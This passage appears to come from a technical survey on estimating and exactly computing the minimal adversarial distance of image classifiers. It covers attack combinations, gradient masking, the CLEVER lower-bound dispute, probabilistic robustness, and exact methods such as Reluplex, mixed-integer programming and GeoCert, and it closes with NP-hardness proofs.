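Different attacks do best on different images, so one can run several and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Scionis and colleagues used 17 robust networks to choose combinations of attacks for limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, then tested the combinations on 13 others. With 12,000 passes, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known distances on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks, although AutoAttack used up to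 7,566 passes at a single radius.

The margin in ℓ∞ was small, with both methods usually above 99%. The comparison also somewhat favours the new combinations, because the best known distances came from the same pool of attacks that the combinations use. AutoAttack had to run at about ten radii per network, and linear interpolation filled in the curve between them. Where the true curve lies below the interpolated line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

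More passes can tighten these upper bounds, but measuring their gap from the true distances requires an exact solver, which is feasible only for small networks.

### Early stopping and a toolbox that lacked it

Siedel and colleagues tried to measure distances with ART, as a practitioner might, and found many of its attacks unsuitable. Its PGD variants and AutoAttack kept going after the model's answer had changed and used the whole budget, while its DeepFool gave loose distances. ART also had a measure called Empirical Robustness that was supposed to stop attacks early, but it worked for only one attack, and the resulting distances weren't competitive.

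Their own method took one small PGD step at a time and stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. Large steps overshoot the decision boundary and make the measured distances cluster at a few values, but small steps take longer. They chose a step size of 0.0003 in ℓ∞, about a thirteenth of a grey level. They then ran a second attack suited to the norm and kept the smaller distance for each image. In ℓ2 this was Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took about 40 times as long as the stepwise PGD but often found a closer adversarial example.

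Two CIFAR-10 networks scored almost the same on a standard test, accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An ordinary network scored 0%, and one trained with random noise and other image alterations scored 1.4%. Their mean adversarial distances were 0.0052 and 0.0102, so the second network withstood changes about twice as large on average.

For a third network, trained on adversarial examples, the attacks found no adversarial examples for 4% of the images. Siedel and colleagues assigned these images the largest distance found on any other image. This is reasonable for a plot, but the resulting mean isn't an upper bound on the true mean, because the attacks gave no upper bound for those images.

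### Gradient masking

An input can look far from a network's decision boundary simply because the gradients are useless to an attacker. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls this gradient masking and notes that the adversarial examples still exist. In the two-input network, this happens around (−0.2, 0), where both ReLUs are off and the score is constant at 1. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is only 0.7 away.

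Masking can also come from rounding. Many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network gives the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't move the boundary, but it raises a lead of 2 for the correct class to 200. The probability of any other class then falls to at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines milder versions of this error as a cause of overestimated robustness. An attack can avoid the problem by using differences between scores, as Carlini and Wagner's does.

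Other defences put a non-differentiable step, such as JPEG compression or rounding pixels to fewer levels, in front of the network. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking usually has to design a new attack for that network, which takes time and may not succeed. Attacks such as HopSkipJump, which need only the network's predicted labels, are a useful check because masked gradients don't affect them.

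### CLEVER and the dispute over it

CLEVER approaches the distance from below. Let g(x) be the predicted class's lead over one rival, and let L be the size of the steepest gradient of g anywhere within radius R of x (measured in the dual norm, as for linear classifiers). Over a change of size ‖δ‖ ≤ R, the lead can fall by at most L‖δ‖, so it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L. Therefore

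distance to that rival ≥ min(g(x)/L, R),

and the smallest value over all rivals is a lower bound on r*(x). With a proved upper limit on L this would be a certificate. CLEVER estimates L instead, as follows:

1. Draw random points from the ball, in batches, and compute the gradient at each.
2. Record the largest gradient size in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme value theory predicts this shape for the maximum of many draws of a quantity that has an upper limit.
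4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as L.

The fitted end can lie above every sampled gradient, which partly allows for steeper places that the samples missed. But the fit uses only the samples. In the two-input network at (0, 0.2), with R = 0.6, the steepest gradient has size 2, which gives a bound of 0.8/2 = 0.4, below the true distance of 0.5. If all the samples missed the region where both ReLUs are on, the largest sampled gradient would have size √2 and the score would be 0.57, which is too high. Samples would easily find a region of that size in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions a steep region can take up a negligible share of the ball.

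Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking makes both CLEVER's estimate and an attack's distance too large, but the attack's distance is still a valid upper bound.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses the raw scores, so saturated probabilities don't affect it. CLEVER also samples gradients at many random points, so some are likely to fall outside any small region where gradients are masked. The paper accepted that non-differentiable steps, such as rounding the input, remained a concern and treated them separately.

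Siedel and colleagues later tested CLEVER on 500 CIFAR-10 images without a masking defence. A score higher than the size of a known adversarial example cannot be a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. The table gives their results with CLEVER's original settings of 1,024 samples and 500 batches.

| Network and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above a known adversarial distance |
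| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Trained with random noise, ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Trained with random noise, ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Trained on adversarial examples, ℓ2 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 14% |

In the fourth row, even the average "lower bound" is above the average upper bound. The percentages count only errors that the attacks could expose, so the real error rates may be higher. The ordinary network had the opposite problem in ℓ1, where its mean score of 0.18 was far below the attack distance of 3.66.

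These results undermine the second part of the reply. Random sampling may well reach points outside a small masked region, but training with random noise flattens a network at exactly the kind of points that CLEVER samples. More samples help only slowly. In ℓ2 on the ordinary network, going from 5 samples and 5 batches to the original settings reduced the share of impossible scores from 37% to 15% but increased the time for 500 images from 15 minutes to 18.5 hours. A CLEVER score is best called an estimated lower bound, and anyone who reports one should also run an attack and count the scores it contradicts.

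Some robustness scores are faster to compute but don't estimate a distance. *RDI* (2025) uses one of a network's last layers to compare how tightly images of the same class are grouped with how far apart the classes are. The score correlates with attack success and takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD evaluation. But it depends only on the network's outputs on unaltered images. Two networks with the same outputs on those images get the same score, however they behave on other inputs, so the score can't give an upper or lower bound on the distance.

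### An error bound that holds near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues asked when a simple estimate comes with a known error. Their method computes the gradient once, at x, and follows that direction in a straight line until the answer changes. Call the length of this line t(x). It is an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance, like the result of any attack. They proved that, for any ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that

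t(x)/ρ ≤ r*(x) ≤ t(x)

for every input within σ of the boundary.

The proof uses two facts about smooth functions. Close to the boundary, the gradient at x points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, which is the ideal direction. A small enough piece of the boundary is also nearly flat, so the distance to it along a slightly wrong direction is not much longer. The proof guarantees the widest zone when ρ is about 1.46, so the estimate would be at most 46% too large in that zone.

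If σ were known, r*(x) would be at least the smaller of σ and t(x)/ρ for every input x, because either x is at least σ from the boundary or the inequality applies. But σ depends on the smallest gradient near the boundary and on the largest second derivative, which measures how sharply the function curves. Calculating these for a deep network means searching a whole region of the input space for the worst point, which is as hard as the original problem. The theorem also assumes a smooth function with no zero gradients on the boundary. A ReLU network has kinks, so Brau and colleagues assume it is a rounded version of some smooth function.

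They therefore estimated σ from test images, as the smallest distance at which the inequality failed. They computed these distances with the penalty attack, so the distances were upper bounds. For CIFAR-10 the estimated zone reached about a quarter of the average distance. They then attacked images inside the zone with changes smaller than t(x)/ρ. They found no adversarial examples on MNIST or the traffic signs, but isolated ones on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. So the theorem gives a guarantee about r*(x), but it doesn't provide a certificate when σ is estimated.

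### The share of nearby points that are misclassified

Another approach is to measure what share of the inputs within a radius are adversarial, instead of how close the nearest one is. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call this share the adversarial density in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. It is one form of probabilistic robustness, which measures how often random changes to an input alter the network's answer. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

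The share of misclassified points in the ball is much easier to bound than the distance to the nearest one. Suppose we draw n random points from the ball and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the true share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 4,603, it is just under 1%, so 4,603 correct classifications let us conclude with 99% confidence that the share is below 0.1%. The calculation is the same for 784 pixels or 150,000, and for a network of any size, because it depends only on p and n. The minimal distance, however, depends on the nearest misclassified point, which any finite number of random samples may miss.

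Precise estimates need more samples. Baluta and colleagues calculate that a standard method needs 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples to decide whether a density exceeds a threshold to within η, with an error probability of at most δ. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is over 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a 152-layer network. Their tool, PROVERO, first runs tests that use fewer samples but can only detect a density well above or below the threshold. It takes more samples only if these tests are inconclusive. If the threshold is 10% and the true density is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. The tool doesn't need access to the network's internals, and Baluta and colleagues ran it on ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons.

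Baluta and colleagues also looked for the largest radius at which the density stays below 0.1%. This radius correlated with the distances found by attacks, but the strength of the correlation varied by network and attack. The correlation with PGD was 0.96 for one MNIST network and 0.69 for another, and for the second network the correlation with Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 0.39. They caution that the radius isn't the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

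With a linear classifier, an adversarial example can be very close to an image even when few points in the surrounding ball are adversarial. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random point in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around it has moved a long way in total but very little in any particular direction. The standard deviation of its movement towards the boundary is about ε/√3072, or 0.018ε. If 0.1% of the ball is adversarial, the boundary is 3.1 standard deviations from the image, or 0.056ε. A test that proves the density is below 0.1% therefore cannot rule out an adversarial example at about 6% of the tested radius. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the figure is 0.8%. This helps explain why random noise did so much less damage than smaller adversarial changes in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST tests.

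Plain sampling can't estimate much smaller densities. If the boundary is a tenth of the radius away on the CIFAR-10 image, only about one sample in 70 million crosses it. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate such small densities in stages. They draw random points, keep the 10% that come closest to changing the answer, copy these to restore the original number, and move the copies at random without letting any get further from changing the answer than the worst of the 10% they kept. Each stage multiplies the estimated density by 0.1, so eight stages reach one in 100 million. On a small collision-detection network, this method found counterexamples for all 172 properties that had any, in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion points took about 3 minutes and missed eight. The method also worked on a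 CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

If the method finds no counterexample, it estimates statistically that the density lies below a chosen cutoff, which could be as low as e⁻²⁵⁰ in their MNIST tests. For the linear classifier above, a density that small would put the boundary at least 0.38ε away. Density cannot be converted to distance this way in general, because a network's adversarial region can be a thin spike of any volume. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexamples may even have zero volume, and that distance may matter more against a capable adversary. They recommend their measure for failures that arise by chance. It is also relevant to randomized smoothing, where the vote depends on how common wrong answers are.

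*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a lower bound on the probability that random noise leaves the network's answer unchanged, instead of estimating that probability by sampling. It starts from a verifier that encloses the network's margin between two linear functions. If the noise has a known distribution, the method can calculate or bound the probability that the lower function stays positive, and the answer is unchanged with at least that probability. When the answer had to hold with a probability of 99.99%, the certified radius was up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case radius on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones. The guarantee covers only random noise, because up to one noisy copy in 10,000 may still get a different answer and an attacker could choose that copy.

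## Computing the exact distance of a small network

An exact method has to find an adversarial example and prove that no closer one exists. This is possible for ReLU networks because fixing which ReLUs are on makes the network linear, and the distance to a linear boundary is easy to compute. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In principle, one can find the nearest boundary point under every pattern and keep the smallest distance.

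### The small network, case by case

The two-input network from the first section has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g = 1 − h1 − h2. Its answer changes from A to B where g reaches 0. Each of the two ReLUs can be on or off, so there are four patterns to check from the input (0, 0).

| h1 | h2 | Score g | Boundary | Smallest ℓ∞ distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 1 | none | none |
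| on | off | 1 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 = 1 | 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5) |
| off | on | 1 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 = 1 | 0.5, at (0.5, −0.5) |
| on | on | 1 − 2·x1 | x1 = 0.5 | 0.5, for example at (0.5, 0) |

If only h1 is on, a boundary point must satisfy x1 + x2 = 1, but two numbers below 0.5 cannot add up to 1. The same argument applies to x1 and −x2 if only h2 is on. If both are on, x1 must reach 0.5. The minimal adversarial distance is therefore exactly 0.5.

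Checking every pattern soon becomes impossible as networks grow. The MNIST network that Carlini, Katz and colleagues studied has 72 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2⁷² patterns (about 4.7 × 10²¹). Practical exact methods therefore have to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

Bastani and colleagues formulated the exact problem in 2016, writing each ReLU as a choice between two sets of linear constraints. They considered it intractable and searched only the linear region around the input. This gives an upper bound on the distance, because the nearest boundary point may lie in another region. In the small network at (0, 0.2), such a search in ℓ2 would find the same point as DeepFool and miss the closer one in the next region.

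### Bisection with a complete verifier

A complete verifier decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, so a binary search over radii can measure the minimal distance. The search tracks the largest radius proved safe and the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far, and runs the verifier at their midpoint. A proof raises the lower bound to the midpoint, and a counterexample reduces the upper bound to the midpoint or below. Each query at least halves the interval, so shrinking it from 0.1 to under 0.001 takes at most seven queries (0.1/2⁷ ≈ 0.0008).

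For the small network at (0, 0), the search could start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, the distance to the adversarial example (0, 1). A query at 0.5 finds a counterexample. The next queries, at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, all return proofs. The lower bound approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so bisection can narrow the interval to any chosen width but can't find the exact value.

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first verifier that researchers used this way. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues ran it on a network with 97% accuracy and three hidden layers of 24 neurons each. For each of 10 MNIST images, they searched for the nearest input that the network would give each of the 9 wrong labels, a total of 90 searches per network and norm. The minimal adversarial distance of an image is the smallest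 of the 9 distances found.

Each query took a lot of computation, so they started from an adversarial example that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found. Six queries are enough to get from a typical starting distance of 0.042 to their precision of 0.001. Reluplex supported only ℓ∞, but they added ℓ1 by writing each absolute value as |z| = ReLU(2z) − z, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. On the ordinary network, 38 of the 90 searches finished in ℓ∞ and only 6 in ℓ1.

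Unfinished queries are a general problem for bisection because the search closes in on the true distance, and the radii near that distance are the hardest to settle. Bosman and colleagues reduce the waiting time by running queries at two radii at once. A proof at the larger radius or a counterexample at the smaller one makes the other query unnecessary. On 12 MNIST networks, this cut the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used about 25% more processor time.

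A search can also give the wrong distance if it treats a timeout as proof that an adversarial example exists. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) doubles the radius until the solver fails to prove robustness within its time limit, and then bisects. There may be no adversarial example at the upper end of the resulting interval, in which case the true distance lies above it. This does no harm in that paper, because the search is meant to pick hard test problems for verifiers. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) bisects between 0 and 16/255 for the same purpose.

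### Minimising the distance as a mixed-integer program

Bisection solves a new problem at every radius. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) instead minimise the distance directly, using a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here, each unstable ReLU gets a variable that is either 0 or 1.

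Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Let a be 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Then y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a = 0 or a = 1.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The remaining constraints have no effect, because z stays between l and u. A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no binary variable, since it is always on or always off.

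The program requires some other class to score at least as high as the original one. To compute the ℓ∞ distance, it adds a variable ε, requires every pixel to change by at most ε, and minimises ε. For ℓ1, it minimises the sum of the absolute changes. For ℓ2, it minimises a quadratic function, which requires a different type of solver but no extra binary variables.

We already have an adversarial example at distance 1 for the small network, so we only need to search within 1 of the origin. Both ReLU inputs then lie between −2 and 2. The constraints for h1 are y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2, y1 ≤ 2·a1 and y1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1). h2 has the same constraints on y2 and a2, with x1 − x2 in place of x1 + x2. The answer changes when y1 + y2 ≥ 1. The four settings of a1 and a2 reproduce the four rows of the table, and the minimum distance is 0.5.

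A solver rarely needs to try all the settings. It can let the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower bound on the distance for a group of settings. If this bound is above the smallest distance found so far, the solver discards the group.

The ranges l and u strongly affect the running time. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough ranges with interval arithmetic, which treats each neuron's inputs as independent. They then solve linear programs for tighter ranges only where the sign is still uncertain. On one MNIST network, their method took 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two magnitudes, it took 4,598 seconds.

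They computed exact distances for 100 MNIST images on networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In ℓ∞, their computation was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The best certified lower bound from the fast incomplete methods they compared was less than half the exact ℓ∞ distance.

### Exact accuracy at one radius

For larger networks, Tjeng and colleagues fixed the radius and checked only whether an adversarial example existed within it. Their best-known result is for a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be provably robust. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the 10,000 test images and certified all the others. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the network misclassified even when unperturbed. The whole test took about 10 hours on eight processors.

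The table compares this exact error rate with the bounds available at the time. Each row describes a separate network with the same architecture, trained for the radius shown.

| ℓ∞ radius | Error without changes | Error under PGD attack | Exact error | Best earlier proved upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
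| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD was almost right at a radius of 0.1 but missed nearly 10 percentage points at 0.4. Most of its failures were on images whose true distance was only slightly below the tested radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius, so that it looks robust to PGD but is still vulnerable.

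### Growing a ball through the linear regions

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, introduced, searches outward from the input. Each on/off pattern corresponds to a region of input space with flat faces. Crossing a face normally switches exactly one ReLU. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the input to every face of its own region, including any piece of the decision boundary, and put the faces in a queue.
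2. Take the nearest face from the queue.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the minimal adversarial distance, so stop.
4. Otherwise, add the faces of the region on the other side to the queue and return to step 2.

This amounts to growing a ball around the input until it touches the boundary. For the input (0, 0.2) and the ℓ2 norm, the first region of the small network has a piece of the decision boundary 0.57 from the input and two faces 0.14 away, at each of which one ReLU switches. One face leads to a region where both ReLUs are on and the boundary is 0.5 away, and the other to a region where both are off and there is no boundary. The next faces meet at the origin, 0.2 away, and lead to the last region, whose boundary is 0.86 away. The nearest face left in the queue is the boundary piece at 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

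The ball's radius is a certificate at every stage (0.14, then 0.2, then 0.5), so stopping the algorithm early still gives a valid lower bound. However, the algorithm has to visit every region that the final ball touches. Jordan and colleagues reduce the number of regions visited by using a proved limit on how fast the scores can change, which lets the search postpone faces where the classifier's lead is large. The limit also gives the search a lower bound above zero at the start.

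The tests of GeoCert used 128 images and two networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. On the network with 70 hidden neurons, the average exact distance was 0.191 in ℓ∞ and 1.555 in ℓ2. GeoCert took 1.3 seconds per image in ℓ∞ and 4.8 in ℓ2, while mixed-integer programming took 0.9 and 4.0. On the network with 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 4.0 seconds in ℓ∞ and 21.9 in ℓ2, while mixed-integer programming took 0.7 and 5.8. The two methods gave the same average distances to three decimal places for both networks and both norms.

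On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within five minutes, but GeoCert's lower bounds on the distance were higher. For one image, GeoCert's bound was 2.25 and the solver's was 2.0. The solver was only tested at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have produced a bound between 2 and 4. Some of GeoCert's advantage may come from that choice of radii.

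### Calibrating attacks and testing a defence

Exact distances show how much an attack overestimates the minimal adversarial distance. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack's distances were within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum on average. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image. For the digit 9 on one network, the exact distances were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's. A small step from the original image towards the true nearest adversarial example was enough for gradient descent to find it, but random steps didn't help much. This suggests that restarting an attack from random points may not correct its worst errors.

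Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared exact distances with the best result from seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The best attack result overestimated the exact distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average, and a fit predicting exact distances from attack distances had an average R² above 0.99. They released both sets of adversarial examples as a dataset, UG100, for testing new attacks. Such a fit could be used to correct attack distances on other images for the same network, but the corrected values would still be estimates, because a good average fit doesn't limit the error on any one image. The fit also can't be made for a large network, because its exact distances aren't available.

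The size of the error depends on the attack and the network. In Jordan and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, the exact ℓ2 distances were on average 31.6% smaller than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the attack overestimated the true distances by almost half.

Exact distances can also test a defence against every possible attack. Carlini and colleagues retrained their small network on adversarial examples made with PGD. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished on both networks, the average ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165. This is an increase of 323%, though they report it as 423%, which is the new distance as a percentage of the old one. The attack overestimated the exact distance by a similar amount on both networks, which is evidence that the training did more than teach the network to resist gradient-based attacks.

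With the defence, the distance became smaller in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases leave out many of the harder cases. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the ℓ∞ searches that finished but 0.063 across all 90. Across all 90 cases, the defence raised the attack's average distance by a factor of 3.5, from 0.063 to 0.219, so the factor of 4.2 may be too high for the full set.

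A third use of the exact distance is to find unsound verifiers. If a verifier certifies a radius larger than the exact distance, it must contain an error. Any adversarial example inside the certified radius would also prove this, but the nearest one can expose smaller errors. For example, if a verifier certified the small network at (0, 0) up to 0.55, the adversarial example at distance 0.5 would reveal the error, but the one at distance 1 would not. Agreement between GeoCert and mixed-integer programming is also a useful check because the two methods search in very different ways.

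### Distances for whole test sets

Bosman and colleagues measured distances for 2,301 network-image pairs. They tested 12 ordinary networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST, leaving out the images each network misclassified. Running two queries at a time, each distance took an average of 11.8 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time, which comes to over 8,000 processor-hours for the whole set. In 61 cases (2.6%), time-outs or other failures left an interval wider than the grid spacing of 0.002.

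These results confirm, without relying on attacks, that the choice of radius can change which of two networks is more robust. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

The distributions of distances were similar for training and test images, and a statistical test found no significant difference for any network. Distances measured on a sample may therefore be informative about new images from the same source. The average rank correlation between two networks' distances was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an image that is easy to attack on one network may be much harder to attack on another. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found significant differences between the distributions for different digits in most cases, which a single average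 would hide.

### How far exact distances reach

Carlini and colleagues say that their result for adversarial training does not guarantee anything about larger networks. They expect a defence that fails on large networks to fail on small ones too, in which case an exact test on a small network would expose it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A defence could also fail on a network of 72 neurons and still work on a larger one, because adversarial training needs a network with enough capacity.

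The largest of the 12 ordinary networks for which Bosman and colleagues found nearly exact distances has four layers, with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. They then tried adversarially trained networks, convolutional networks and colour images, allowing an hour for each query. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the grid spacing was one grey level, or about 0.004. The table shows how often failed queries left a gap, how often every query failed, and the average width of the interval when at least one query succeeded.

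| Network and dataset | Training | Failed queries left a gap | No answer at any radius | Average interval width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four layers, MNIST | ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Four layers, MNIST | adversarial (PGD) | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | adversarial (PGD) | 98% | 0% | 0.037 |
| Seven layers, traffic signs | ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
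| Seven layers, traffic signs | adversarial (PGD) | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | adversarial (PGD) | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |

The convolutional and traffic-sign rows give valid lower and upper bounds, but an interval 0.029 wide covers more than seven grey levels. A narrow interval can be uninformative too. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with residual connections, the average width was only one grid step, but for some images the lower end was zero, so the measurement showed only that the distance was at most one grey level. Measuring that distance would require a finer grid.

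Adversarial training made most of these networks harder to measure. Carlini and colleagues had seen the opposite on their small network, where 81 of 90 ℓ∞ searches finished after adversarial training, compared with 38 before. They checked whether the retrained network switched fewer ReLUs between the original image and the adversarial example, but found no significant difference. The reason the searches became easier remained unclear.

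Checking robustness at a single radius is feasible for much larger networks than computing the exact distance. Tjeng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at radius 8/255 and left only 0.31% of the images undecided, but the network misclassified 73% of the images without any change, and those needed no proof. The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty. Verifying an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs took 312 seconds per image and timed out on 16% of the images, because on average 298 of the ReLUs were unstable.

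In ℓ0, the distance is a whole number of pixels, so a proof of robustness at 4 pixels and an adversarial example at 5 would show that the distance is exactly 5. *FocusBranch* (2026) comes close to making this practical for small numbers of pixels. With a limit of 30 minutes for most networks and an hour for the largest, it proved robustness in 99.8% of candidate cases at 3 pixels, 98.8% at 4 and 86.6% at 5. These results still come from separate checks at fixed radii. *FocusBranch* reports results only at 3 pixels for its largest network and its CIFAR-10 network, because its bounds on them are so loose that it relies heavily on mixed-integer programming.

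## Why the exact distance becomes too costly for large networks

The exact methods of the previous section run out of time on networks that are small by current standards. A better algorithm could handle larger networks, but complexity theory shows that no algorithm can remove the limit for every network unless a widely held conjecture is false.

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies given linear constraints on both the network's inputs and its outputs.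 For robustness in ℓ∞, the input constraints describe the ball, and the output constraints require a rival class to score at least as high as the original one.

An adversarial example is quick to check, but there is no known kind of proof of robustness that is always quick to check. If every robust input had a short proof that was quick to check, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which is thought to be false. So on some networks, even the shortest proof of robustness may be too long to be practical, regardless of which program searches for it.

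### A formula written as a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Katz and colleagues turn the formula into a network with one input per variable, using 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three parts have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

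y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

An example in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) includes the clause "not X0, or X1, or not X2". Three of the clause's eight cases are enough to show how it works.

| x0, x1, x2 | Values of the three parts | Sum | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The network needs the ReLU because, without it, y in the last row would be 3, and the surplus could make up for false clauses elsewhere. The network's output is the sum of the y values, so with m clauses it reaches m only if every clause is true. A program that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

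This works as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every value in between. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of every clause add up to 1.5, so every y is 1 and every formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a few ReLUs meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that these also allow values in the middle, and replaced them with a calculation of |x − 0.5|, which must equal 0.5. They also filled a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP, and the theorem still holds.

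Their simplest construction has one hidden layer, and it ties 3-SAT directly to the minimal adversarial distance. For a formula with v variables, the network computes

F(x) = Σ |xᵢ − 0.5| − Σ ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. As long as all inputs are between 0 and 1, F is at most v/2, and it reaches v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Now let a classifier answer B when F is at least v/2 and A otherwise, and start from the input where every value is 0.5. The minimal ℓ∞ distance is exactly 0.5 if the formula can be satisfied, and greater than 0.5 if it can't. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 ReLUs.

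So the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays hard when every weight and bias is one of three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). But capping the number of ReLUs also caps the number of on/off patterns, so the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

### Approximating the distance is hard too

An approximate distance would be enough for many purposes, but Weng and colleagues also proved a limit on how closely the distance can be approximated efficiently. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every ReLU network with n neurons, a lower bound on the minimal ℓ1 distance that is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true value, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

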